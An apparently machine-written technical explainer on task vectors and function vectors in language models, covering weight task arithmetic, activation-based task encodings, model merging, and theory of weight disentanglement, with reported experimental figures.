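# Task vectors and function vectors: how language models encode what they are asked to do, and whether the encodings form a space of skills

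## What are task vectors and function vectors?

A task vector is a list of numbers that, when added in the right place inside a language model, makes the model perform a particular task, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb into the past tense. Researchers have found such vectors in a model's weights, which stay fixed while the model runs, and in its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each prompt. A function vector is an activation vector built from the outputs of a few components that measurably drive the model's answer. These vectors are useful for editing models with little compute and for studying how a model represents the task it has been given, as opposed to the answer.

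### One task, two routes

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with 494 million weights, on naming a country's capital. Given a bare template with only the country's name, the model produced the right capital 1.9% of the time. With sixteen country–capital pairs before the same query, it reached 97.0%. When they instead trained all the model's weights further on those sixteen pairs, it reached 88.6% with the bare template.

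In both cases, the model must have known the test countries' capitals since its original training, because they were not among the sixteen countries. The bare template did not indicate the task, but examples in the prompt or further training can. Neither method is better in general. When the task was to double a number, further training reached 99.8% and examples in the prompt only 80.6%.

Further training of this sort is called fine-tuning. Pre-training sets a model's weights by making it predict the next word across a very large body of text; fine-tuning continues the process on a small dataset with one purpose, and the weights shift a little. Subtract the old weights from the new ones and the remainder is a weight task vector. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define it as

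τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pre-trained)

where θ stands for all the weights in a row. To apply the vector to a model of the same architecture, one computes θ(new) = θ + λτ, with a scaling factor λ that they choose on held-out data. If λ is 1 and the starting point is the original pre-trained model, this simply gives back the fine-tuned model, so the definition by itself claims nothing. It becomes interesting when λ is negative or when the vectors of several tasks go into one model, and Ilharco and colleagues found that arithmetic of this kind often works. For Qwen2.5-0.5B the vector has 494 million entries, one per weight.

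In-context learning means performing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Whatever identifies the task must therefore be in the model's activations. An instruction can also specify the task. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compares a prompt containing the examples Japan–Tokyo, Chile–Santiago and France–Paris with a plain instruction to map a country to its capital. Given Egypt, the model should answer Cairo in both cases, but it may not represent the task the same way internally.

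### Where the activations sit

The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token position. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to them. The running vector at a position is called the residual stream, and its value after a given layer is a hidden state. Qwen2.5-0.5B has 24 layers, and each hidden state has 896 entries.

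Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the step from one layer to the next, at the last token of the prompt, as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + Σⱼ a(ℓ, j)

Here h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, m(ℓ) is the output of that layer's multilayer perceptron, and a(ℓ, j) is the output of attention head j in the same layer. An attention head brings information from other token positions to the current one, and a multilayer perceptron transforms the information already there. The model computes its next word from the last token's hidden state after the final layer.

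Because the equation only adds vectors, an experimenter can add another, for example after layer 9, and it will reach the later layers in the same way as one produced by an attention head. Only attention heads move information between positions, so the example pairs at the start of a prompt can affect the answer at its end only through those heads. This is why Todd and colleagues looked for the task's encoding in them.

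Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, isolated the trace more directly. They gave a model pairs of the form France → Paris and saved the hidden state at the final arrow from a middle layer. They then ran the model on a prompt containing only a new country and an arrow, and replaced the hidden state at the arrow with the saved one. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, named the right capital 19% of the time from the bare prompt, 72% with the saved state inserted, and 80% with the examples. For the 13-billion-weight version of LLaMA, the figures were 17%, 84% and 86%. The saved state is an activation task vector. In LLaMA 13B it has 5,120 entries, and inserting it raises accuracy on this task nearly as much as giving the examples does.

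Todd and colleagues define a function vector more narrowly. They average the output of each selected attention head over many prompts for one task, then add the averages. In GPT-J they use 10 of the 448 heads. In one example, GPT-J continued a sentence beginning "When you think of Netherlands" with tulips, windmills and cheese, but continued it with Amsterdam when they added the country–capital function vector.

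### Correlation, intervention and similarity

It is fairly easy to find a pattern in a model's activations that correlates with a task. A common method is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the task from the hidden states. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain information about the task, but the model may not use it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that probing is correlational, and that causal claims are better supported when researchers change the information inside the network and measure the effect on its behaviour.

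Hendel and colleagues report both correlational and causal evidence. They computed 50 vectors for every task, each from a different set of examples, and found that each task's vectors formed their own cluster in a two-dimensional plot, which shows a correlation between vector and task. They then gave the model a prompt with examples of verbs turning into their past tense, but injected a vector from a prompt about gerunds (go → going). The model answered with the correct gerund 95% of the time. In two other pairings of conflicting tasks, the model performed the injected vector's task in 77% and 78% of cases. These results show that the vector affects which task the model performs, since swapping it would have made no difference if it merely accompanied the task.

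The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, so only direction counts. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. In high-dimensional spaces, random directions usually have cosines close to 0. With 896 entries, the typical size is about 0.03, or one over the square root of 896. A cosine of 0.3 between two tasks may therefore be far from accidental, even though it looks small. But hidden states are not random directions, so a measured baseline is safer than a calculated one. Skianis and Likas, comparing shifts in hidden states, got 0.04 from a random change to the weights. Cosine similarity is also only correlational. Two vectors can point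 in much the same direction even if neither can replace the other, and testing whether they can requires an injection.

### How the names came about

The terminology developed piecemeal within about a year. Ilharco and colleagues coined "task vector" in December 2022 for differences between weights. In May 2023, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick described something close to the activation version, without using the name, in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They saved what one of GPT-2 Medium's multilayer perceptrons added to the residual stream at the step where the model turns a country into its capital. When they added this vector during a run on a nonsense prompt, with China represented in the residual stream, it promoted the correct capital. The effect on capitals was smaller in GPT-J.

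Two groups then published within weeks of each other in October 2023. Hendel and colleagues reused Ilharco's term "task vector", explaining in a footnote that they were overloading it because their vectors had a similar motivation. Todd and colleagues, who worked independently, chose "function vector" and called the other group's object a cousin of theirs. They also distinguished function vectors, which researchers find already present in the model, from weight task vectors, which researchers create and add to it. This distinction is valid but limited, because a function vector is an average over many prompts, summed over attention heads that researchers selected, and a single run of the model need not contain exactly that vector.

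Liu, Ye and colleagues proposed in-context vectors in November 2023 to steer a model's behaviour. *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which takes pairs of texts, such as a toxic sentence and its polite rewrite, and computes the main direction in which the model's hidden states differ between the two. The user then adds that direction at every layer and token position, at an adjustable strength.

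Brumley and colleagues also compared in-context vectors with function vectors on Llama 2-Chat. When asked to capitalise a word, the model was right 97.1% of the time with a function vector and 66.5% with an in-context vector. On turning negative reviews into positive text, it scored 86.5% with the in-context vector but only 15.4% with the function vector, below the 23.8% it scored with neither. They tuned the strength of the in-context vectors but not of the function vectors, so the second comparison somewhat favours in-context vectors.

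Later papers use these terms loosely. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses "task vector" as the main name and mentions the other two as concurrent work, while *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) does the same with "function vector" as the main name. The definition of a task vector has also changed. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) credits task vectors to both Hendel's group and Todd's, and describes them as hidden states averaged over many prompts. *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components* (Horiba, Cho and Yakoh, 2026) defines a task vector as the hidden state when the prompt contains task information minus the hidden state when it does not, averaged over 256 queries. The task information can be either a written instruction or a set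 of examples.

*Learning without training* (2025) uses the terms "weight task vectors" and "activation task vectors". These longer names are useful because two papers on "task vectors" may describe objects that have little in common except the name. The four objects in their original forms compare as follows.

| Object | Where it lives | What it is computed from | How it is applied |
|---|---|---|---|
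| Weight task vector (Ilharco and colleagues, December 2022) | The weights, with one entry per weight | The weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it | Added to the weights before the model runs, with a scaling factor |
| Activation task vector (Hendel and colleagues, October 2023) | The residual stream at the last prompt token, in one middle layer | The hidden state at that point while the model processes examples | Replaces the hidden state at the same layer when the model processes a new query without examples |
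| Function vector (Todd and colleagues, October 2023) | The residual stream, as a sum of attention-head outputs | The average outputs, over prompts for one task, of a few heads chosen for their causal effect | Added to the hidden state at the last token, in one layer about a third of the way through the model |
| In-context vector (Liu and colleagues, November 2023) | The residual stream, across all layers | The main direction of difference between the hidden states of paired demonstrations | Added at every layer and every token position, with adjustable strength |

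An activation task vector and a function vector from the same model have the same number of entries, so one can compute their cosine similarity directly. A weight task vector has a different number of entries, so one can compare it with the other two only by their effects on the model's output or by how each kind of vector positions a set of tasks relative to one another.

Both founding papers contain some evidence of such an arrangement. Ilharco and colleagues found that the weight vectors of different image-classification tasks were mostly close to perpendicular, and that the largest exceptions came from related tasks, such as reading handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs. Hendel and colleagues studied 18 language tasks and found that activation task vectors from the same category, such as translation, tended to lie near each other. Both sets of tasks are small, and a two-dimensional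 plot is weak evidence about distances in a space of several thousand dimensions.

Researchers can also map tasks using benchmark scores, without looking inside any model. Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on certain others, and factor analysis condenses these patterns into a few underlying abilities. This map is based on differences between many models, while a map of task vectors describes the inside of one, so the two need not agree. If each task has a vector, are the vectors of related tasks close together, and does their arrangement resemble the abilities that benchmark scores suggest?

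## What can be done by adding and subtracting fine-tuned weights?

Ilharco and colleagues used weight task vectors to edit models in three ways, each with the formula θ(new) = θ + λτ. They subtracted a vector to make a model worse at a task, added several vectors to get one model that does several tasks, and combined three vectors to improve performance on a fourth task for which they had no labelled training data. Their 2022 experiments used image classifiers and small language models, but work on larger language models still uses the same operations.

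### A model with four weights

Suppose a model has only four weights, θ(pre) = (1.0, 0.5, −0.2, 0.8). Fine-tuning on task A changes them to (1.4, 0.5, −0.2, 0.6). Fine-tuning on task B, again starting from θ(pre), changes them to (1.0, 0.2, −0.1, 0.9). The two task vectors are

τ(A) = (0.4, 0, 0, −0.2)

τ(B) = (0, −0.3, 0.1, 0.1)

To make the model worse at A, one subtracts τ(A). With λ = 1 this gives (0.6, 0.5, −0.2, 1.0), so each weight that fine-tuning on A changed has moved the same distance from its original value in the opposite direction. To get a model that does both tasks, one adds both vectors, which gives (1.4, 0.2, −0.1, 0.7). Each of the first three weights matches its value in the specialist that changed it. The fourth falls between the two specialists' values, because fine-tuning on A lowered it to 0.6 and fine-tuning on B raised it to 0.9. With λ = 0.5 the result is (1.2,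 0.35, −0.15, 0.75), which is the average of the two specialists.

This arithmetic is not guaranteed to produce weights that work, since a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. There is also no formula for λ, so Ilharco and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in small steps and measured the results. Each value required another evaluation but no further training. When subtracting from an image classifier, they kept the largest λ at which the model retained at least 95% of its accuracy on a control task. When subtracting from a language model, they kept the largest λ at which perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, stayed within 0.5 points of the original. When adding vectors, they used a single λ for the whole sum. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 were often close to the best, though the best value varied considerably between sets of tasks.

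### Subtraction

The image experiments used CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by matching it against short text descriptions of the possible classes. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on eight datasets, including satellite photographs, traffic signs, car models and handwritten digits, and then subtracted each task vector in turn from the pre-trained weights. In the largest model, ViT-L/14, accuracy on the dataset whose vector was subtracted fell on average from 64.8% to 19.0%. Accuracy on the control task, a broad collection of object photographs called ImageNet, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

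The results vary widely between datasets. Accuracy at recognising types of scene fell from 68.3% to 50.8%, but accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%. A model that had lost all information about the ten digits would still guess right about 10% of the time, so a model that scores well below that must still distinguish them to some extent and then choose the wrong label. The operation is called "forgetting", but in this case it seems to redirect the model's answers more than it erases information about the digits.

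For text, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. They then generated 1,000 texts from each model, using a provocative opening. A classifier marked 4.8% of the original model's texts as toxic, and 0.8% of the edited model's. Perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9, the most their rule allowed. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, a more obvious remedy, left 1.8% of texts toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2. Subtraction worked less well in smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, the toxic share fell only from 3.7% to 2.5%.

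The effect of subtracting a task vector depends on the vector's direction, not just its size. Ilharco and colleagues tested this by replacing the task vector with a random vector of the same length in every layer. In ViT-L/14, the random vector lowered target accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 45.8 for the task vector, and ImageNet accuracy ended at 72.9% in both cases. In GPT-2 Large, the random vector left the share of toxic outputs at 4.8%.

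The other comparison was gradient ascent, which trains a model to increase its loss on the target task. CLIP's accuracy on the target task fell to 3.9%, but its ImageNet accuracy also fell, to 16.3%. GPT-2 Large stopped producing toxic text only because it could no longer produce coherent language, and its perplexity rose above ten billion. A low score on the target task is therefore easy to achieve and means little unless the model is also tested on a control task.

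This comparison was not quite fair, though, because λ moderated the effect of the task vector and gradient ascent had no such control. In an appendix, Ilharco and colleagues moved the weights only part of the way towards the gradient-ascent model, and got a better trade-off than with subtraction. They suggest this method when the model already strongly shows the unwanted behaviour. Fine-tuning then changes little, and the vector gives no clear direction to move away from. This is an awkward limitation of subtraction, since a behaviour that a model already shows strongly is often the one people most want to remove.

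Later methods do much better on the same CLIP test. In a comparison in *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), vectors from a modified form of fine-tuning that limits interference reduced target accuracy to 3.7%, with ImageNet accuracy at 73.0%.

### Addition

Ilharco and colleagues compared merged models with the specialists they replace, dividing a merged model's accuracy on each task by that of the model fine-tuned on that task alone. This normalised accuracy averaged 98.9% when they added pairs of CLIP vectors. With all eight vectors available, the best merged model reached 91.2% across the eight tasks. That model may not be the sum of all eight, because the best combination usually left some vectors out.

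Training a single model on all eight datasets together gave 99.4%. Addition loses about nine points on eight tasks, while joint training loses less than one. But addition needs no access to the training data and no further training when someone wants to include another task.

The method also worked on models that other people had trained. Ilharco and colleagues took six versions of T5, a text-to-text language model, from the public repository Hugging Face. These models had been fine-tuned for tasks ranging from summarising news to judging film reviews. Merging them in pairs kept 96.7% of the specialists' performance on average, and some merged models did better than the specialists. The researchers also tested whether a vector from elsewhere could improve a model at its own task. They tried 427 public vectors on T5 models fine-tuned for four text classification tasks and chose the best vector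 for each task on held-out data. The average score rose only from 78.1 to 78.6.

### Analogy

The third operation follows the pattern "A is to B as C is to D". Suppose one wants to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative but has labels only for Amazon reviews. Ilharco and colleagues estimated the missing vector as

τ(Yelp sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon sentiment) + [τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)]

The two vectors in brackets come from training on unlabeled reviews. Their difference should represent the change from Amazon's language to Yelp's, separately from the task of judging sentiment.

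For the smallest T5 model, fine-tuning on Amazon labels alone gave 88.6% accuracy on Yelp, the analogy gave 89.9%, and fine-tuning on Yelp labels gave 91.1%. The analogy therefore closed about half the gap between the two kinds of fine-tuning. For the largest model, the three figures were 95.0%, 95.1% and 95.5%, so the gap was only 0.5 points.

By combining vectors for "queen", "man" and "woman", Ilharco and colleagues raised ViT-L/14's accuracy on pictures of kings from 0% to 100%, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell by one point. They had only 50 pictures in each category. In a larger test, they combined vectors for sketches and photographs in the same way. For example, they estimated a vector for sketches of lions from the vectors for photographs of lions, photographs of dogs and sketches of dogs. The method improved accuracy by 3.4 points on average, about as much as collecting and labelling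 a hundred training examples.

### What the models must have in common

Because the arithmetic works weight by weight, all the models must have the same architecture. Ilharco and colleagues also used only models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, matters too. Higher rates hurt individual models somewhat and merged models more. The authors suspect that this explains some of the uneven results with downloaded language models, whose training they did not control. The random seed made little difference when they varied it for two image tasks. Fine-tuning did not have to run to the end either. The vector soon pointed in nearly its final direction, and adding two vectors taken after a few hundred of the 2,000 training steps worked about as well as adding the final ones.

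### Removing unwanted behaviour from larger language models

More recent studies apply weight arithmetic to models that follow instructions. Editing weights requires access to them, so these studies mostly use open models with about 8 billion weights or fewer.

*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) tested subtraction on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using prompts that draw out an undesirable trait. Another language model graded how strongly the trait appeared. Subtracting the "evil" vector lowered the score for that trait from 95.4 to 8.6, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 68.3% to 67.6%. Scores for the other two traits fell less, from 97.5 to 26.0 for hallucination and from 92.1 to 32.3 for sycophancy.

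Perin and colleagues used plain subtraction as a baseline for their own method, which calculates a weight change from the model's activations without fine-tuning. Their method left lower scores than subtraction on all three traits, though subtraction might have done better if researchers who favored it had tuned it. Adding the vector raised the evil score from 0 to 95.6 under ordinary prompts. It also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.1% to 60.0%, so fine-tuning on evil responses had changed more than the trait.

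The effect of one subtraction may also be a poor predictor of the effect of several. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) considers successive requests to remove knowledge, and argues that the small loss of general performance from each subtraction builds up.

*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) examined robot controllers built on vision-language models. In the clearest case, subtracting one skill's vector reduced success at that skill to 0%, while a control skill stayed at 90%. A selective result like this was possible in only two of five pairs of skills, and adding two skill vectors never produced one. In the same case, at λ = 1, addition reduced the control skill to 0% while the target skill was still at 65%, each measured over 20 trials. In Ilharco and colleagues' image experiments, by contrast, adding two vectors did almost no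 harm.

### Reusing instruction tuning and reasoning

Companies usually release a language model in a pre-trained version and an "Instruct" version, which is trained further to follow instructions. Developers have to repeat that further training for each new pre-trained version. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tested whether they could reuse the previous version's vector instead. They subtracted the weights of pre-trained Llama 3.0 8B from those of Llama 3.0 8B Instruct and added the difference to pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives percentage accuracy on IFEval (instruction-following), GSM8K, MATH (harder mathematics problems) and MMLU.

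| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pre-trained | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 |
| The same model plus the Llama 3.0 vector | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.0 8B Instruct | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 |

On IFEval the edited model beats the official Llama 3.1 Instruct, without any training. On the other three tests it scores almost the same as the older Llama 3.0 Instruct, and on MATH it is 20 points behind the official Llama 3.1 Instruct. In the reverse experiment, Lin and colleagues added the Llama 3.1 vector to pre-trained Llama 3.0, and MATH accuracy rose from 17.3% to 44.7%, above the 28.8% of Llama 3.0 Instruct. The edited model's mathematical ability seems to depend more on the vector than on the pre-trained model it is added to. Reusing an old vector therefore avoids retraining but does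 not provide the improvements made in the newer training.

These two Llama versions are closely related. To test how closely related models need to be, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, on the same mathematics data. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning. Adding the vector from the checkpoint just before it raised the score to 77.1%, slightly more than the 75.5% from fine-tuning the last checkpoint directly. Adding the vector from the earliest checkpoint lowered the score from 65.5% to 19.6%. Sharing an architecture and a training run is therefore not enough if the model has changed too much between checkpoints.

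*Reasoning Vectors* (Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem, 2025) tried to isolate reasoning using two versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B. One was fine-tuned on worked mathematics problems, and the other was also trained on the same problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Subtracting the first version's weights from the second's should remove what both had learned from the data. Adding the resulting vector to the Instruct version raised GSM8K accuracy from 45.1% to 47.7%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 33.4%.

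This is weak evidence that the vector contains reasoning ability. The gain is small and comes from a single run. The abstract's larger figure of 4.9 points includes the effect of telling the edited model to think step by step, an instruction the baseline did not get. The drop after subtraction is more impressive, but general damage to the model could explain it, because Zbeeb and colleagues did not test a random vector of the same size.

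### Merging specialists

People have uploaded thousands of fine-tuned language models. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) tested whether adding such models' vectors produces a better general model. They collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion weights, merged random subsets of each twelve, and ran the results on 16 benchmarks. Of six merging methods, only the original task arithmetic, which in effect averaged the vectors, gave reliable gains.

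The gains were small. Merges of two fine-tuned versions beat the original model only about half the time. Merges of six or more always beat it, but even with all twelve the average improvement was about 1%. Two other, more elaborate methods made the models worse as the number of versions grew. Still, only a quarter of the individual versions beat the original model on these benchmarks, so the merged models were better than most of the versions they combined. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, no merge of four or more versions matched the best single version.

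These results are compatible with the high figures from 2022 because the two studies measured different things. Ilharco and colleagues tested whether a merged model kept each specialist's skill at its own task. Hitit and colleagues tested whether merging improved general ability, which most of the specialists were not trained to improve.

Few studies of models trained by reinforcement learning compare merged models with jointly trained ones, which is the harder test. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) does so with Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark of multi-step work in simulated apps. One copy of the model was trained on the easy tasks and another on the medium tasks. The two were merged using two refinements of plain addition, and the results were compared with a model trained on both sets. All the trained models completed between 12% and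 16% of 168 test tasks, against 6.6% for the original, and no difference between them was statistically significant. With so few tasks, the study could easily have missed a real difference of several points. Each specialist alone also did not differ significantly from the jointly trained model, so merging had little to combine.

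## Why does weight arithmetic work, and when does it fail?

A neural network multiplies weights together from layer to layer, so two changes that each work alone may not work together. For example, a toy network that computes f(x) = w₁w₂x outputs x when w₁ = w₂ = 1. Raising either weight alone to 2 adds x to the output. Raising both makes the output 4x, an increase of 3x instead of 2x. The extra x comes from the product of the two changes, and a real network contains an enormous number of such products.

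The surplus shrinks quickly when the changes are small. If each weight rises by 0.1, the output becomes 1.21x, and 0.01x of that is surplus. Fine-tuning often moves the weights only a short distance, so an early explanation of weight arithmetic was that fine-tuned models stay in a range where the network is almost linear in its weights. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard tested this explanation on CLIP in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), using the same eight image tasks as Ilharco and colleagues.

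### The linear explanation

Near the pre-trained weights, one can approximate a network by

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀)

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) measures how fast the output for input x changes with each weight. This approximation holds the gradient fixed at its value for the pre-trained weights, so the combined effect of two task vectors is the sum of their separate effects.

The neural tangent kernel compares the gradients for two inputs by multiplying them entry by entry and summing:

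k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ∇f(x′; θ₀)

A small training step on x′ also changes the output for x when the kernel's value is large, and leaves it unchanged when the value is zero. In an infinitely wide network, the linear approximation is exact, and training amounts to prediction with this kernel. Real networks have finite width, so the approximation may not hold for them.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues applied ordinary CLIP task vectors to the linear approximation of the network instead of the network itself. Accuracy on single tasks fell clearly. With all eight vectors added, the smallest model, ViT-B/32, scored 71.4% as a normal network and 57.1% in its linear version, compared with 48.4% before any editing. The approximation leaves out the products of weight changes, so those products must help addition work.

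The linear approximation is still useful when fine-tuning is short. *Model Merging* (2026) shows that the resulting task vectors are approximately negative gradients of the training loss. This is exact after a single step of plain gradient descent, and the sum of two task vectors then equals one step of training on both tasks together. This may be why Ilharco and colleagues got good results by adding task vectors from early in fine-tuning.

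### Weight disentanglement

If near-linearity is not the reason, something else must keep the tasks apart. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call it weight disentanglement. For two tasks whose inputs do not overlap, the condition is

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁) if x belongs to task 1

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + λ₂τ₂) if x belongs to task 2

f(x; θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀) if x belongs to neither

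Adding a vector for car models, for example, must not change how the model classifies any handwritten digit. The network's response to each vector can be nonlinear, as long as the vector affects outputs only on inputs from its own task.

No real model meets this condition perfectly, so they measure the deviation with a disentanglement error:

ξ(λ₁, λ₂) = P₁(merged ≠ edited with τ₁) + P₂(merged ≠ edited with τ₂)

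P₁ is the share of task 1's inputs on which the merged model and the model with only λ₁τ₁ predict different classes, and P₂ is the corresponding share for task 2. If adding the second vector changes 5% of the predictions on task 1 and adding the first changes 10% on task 2, the error is 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. In ViT-B/32, the error was small near the pre-trained weights and grew once the scaling factors exceeded 1. This fits the earlier finding that the best factor for a sum is usually well below 1, although the error is zero by definition when both factors are zero.

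Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, object that weight disentanglement describes the desired result without explaining its cause. They prove that, in the linear approximation, disentanglement follows if the tasks rely on separate internal features of the pre-trained model. They concede that such separation is rare in practice because different tasks often share features.

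Pre-training seems to be necessary. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned randomly initialised copies of ViT-B/32 on the eight tasks. These specialists averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the model built from the sum of their task vectors scored 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network (5.3%). The linear version also failed, with 27.8% for the specialists and 3.8% for the sum. The linear version has no products of weight changes, so the vectors must have changed the outputs on one another's inputs. According to *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025), it is an open question which features of pre-training prevent this.

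### Fine-tuning in the tangent space

The linear version of CLIP kept a larger share of its specialists' accuracy after merging than the normal network did (81.9% against 76.5% for ViT-B/32). Its merged accuracy was lower only because its specialists were weaker, since their vectors came from fine-tuning the normal network. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the linear approximation directly, which is called fine-tuning in the tangent space, the space of functions that the approximation can reach.

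Most of the lost single-task accuracy came back, and the merged models improved. For ViT-B/32, average accuracy after adding eight vectors rose from 71.4% with ordinary fine-tuning to 76.5%. For ViT-L/14, it rose from 85.1% to 88.5%. Subtraction improved more. In ViT-L/14, it reduced accuracy on the target task to 7.9%, compared with 18.0% under ordinary fine-tuning, with ImageNet accuracy at 72.5% in both cases.

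Linearity removes the surplus from multiplied changes, but each vector's remaining effect, τᵀ∇f(x; θ₀), must also be close to zero on the other tasks' inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues examined this by breaking the kernel down into its eigenfunctions, which are fixed patterns over the inputs. Every function the kernel can learn is a weighted sum of these patterns. If a task needs only eigenfunctions that are zero outside its own inputs, learning it cannot disturb another task. The researchers trained ViT-B/32 on satellite images and found that the eigenfunctions it used were much stronger on those images than on pictures of cars. Such concentration is sufficient for disentanglement but not always necessary, because eigenfunctions that spread over both tasks can sometimes cancel out on one of them.

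Training the linear version takes more time and memory than ordinary fine-tuning. In *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) measured 0.70 seconds per training step for ViT-B/32, compared with 0.37 for ordinary fine-tuning, and over 50% more memory use. The benefit also does not reliably extend to language models. In T5-Large, tangent-space fine-tuning lowered the merged model's average accuracy from 75.4% to 69.4%.

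### Related, unrelated and opposed tasks

One task's vector can help with a related task, although any effect on another task counts as a failure of disentanglement. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, proved results that depend on how the tasks are related, without assuming that the network is linear in its weights.

The proofs apply to a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and to tasks with two possible labels. Each task has a characteristic vector μ. Every token in an input is μ, −μ or one of several irrelevant vectors, and the label depends on whether μ or −μ occurs more often. Two tasks with vectors μ₁ and μ₂ are aligned if α = μ₁ᵀμ₂ is positive, irrelevant to each other if it is zero, and contradictory if it is negative. The merged model has weights θ₀ + τ₁ + λτ₂.

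For addition, the merged model does well on both tasks if α is zero or positive and λ is at least 1 − α + β, where β is a small constant. When the tasks are strongly aligned, the second vector needs only a small weight, because the first already provides much of what the second task needs. When the tasks are contradictory, no value of λ makes the model do well on both.

Negation aims to produce a model that fails at task 2 but still performs task 1. If the tasks are irrelevant to each other, any λ of zero or below works, as long as its magnitude is not too large. If they are contradictory, a range of negative values works. If they are aligned, a suitable λ exists only if the alignment is not too strong, since what harms task 2 also harms task 1.

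A third theorem concerns new tasks, which analogies are also meant to solve, though its setting differs from theirs. It assumes that the known tasks' patterns are perpendicular. The overlap between known pattern i and the new task's pattern is γᵢ, and the weight on known vector i is λᵢ. The weighted sum of the known vectors solves the new task if Σλᵢγᵢ and Σλᵢγᵢ² both exceed 1 by some margin and no λᵢ is too large. If the new pattern overlaps only one known pattern, with γ = 0.8, that vector needs a weight above 1/0.64, or about 1.6. If it overlaps none, no weights satisfy the theorem's conditions.

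Li and colleagues checked the first two theorems with a small image transformer that judged whether digits were odd or even. In task 1, nearly all odd digits were red and nearly all even digits were green. Task 2 had three versions, in which colour was uninformative, followed the same rule, or followed the reverse rule. The table gives percentage accuracy on task 1 and then task 2, with the best λ for each purpose.

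| Relationship | Adding both tasks | Unlearning task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 91.8 and 88.4 | 95.0 and 50.3 |
| Aligned | 95.6 and 92.5 | 95.2 and 90.5 |
| Contradictory | 79.5 and 62.5 | 94.2 and 5.0 |

The results match the prediction. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the model lost task 2 in the irrelevant case. In the contradictory case, 5.0% accuracy means it nearly always gave the opposite answer, as expected if it applied task 1's colour rule to digits with the colours reversed.

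The theorem on negation does not cover removing something that a model learned in pre-training. Its proof starts from random weights, so the model has no existing ability to lose, and for irrelevant tasks λ = 0 already counts as success. The proof for addition also starts from random weights, the condition in which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that addition failed. The simple data keep the tasks apart in the proof, whereas pre-training seems largely responsible for keeping them apart in real networks.

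### Collisions between weights

Interference can also be described more concretely, in terms of individual weights. In the earlier four-weight example, fine-tuning on task A changed the fourth weight by −0.2 and fine-tuning on task B changed it by +0.1, so the sum suits neither task. Fine-tuning also makes many small changes that matter little to the model's own task but add noise to a merged model.

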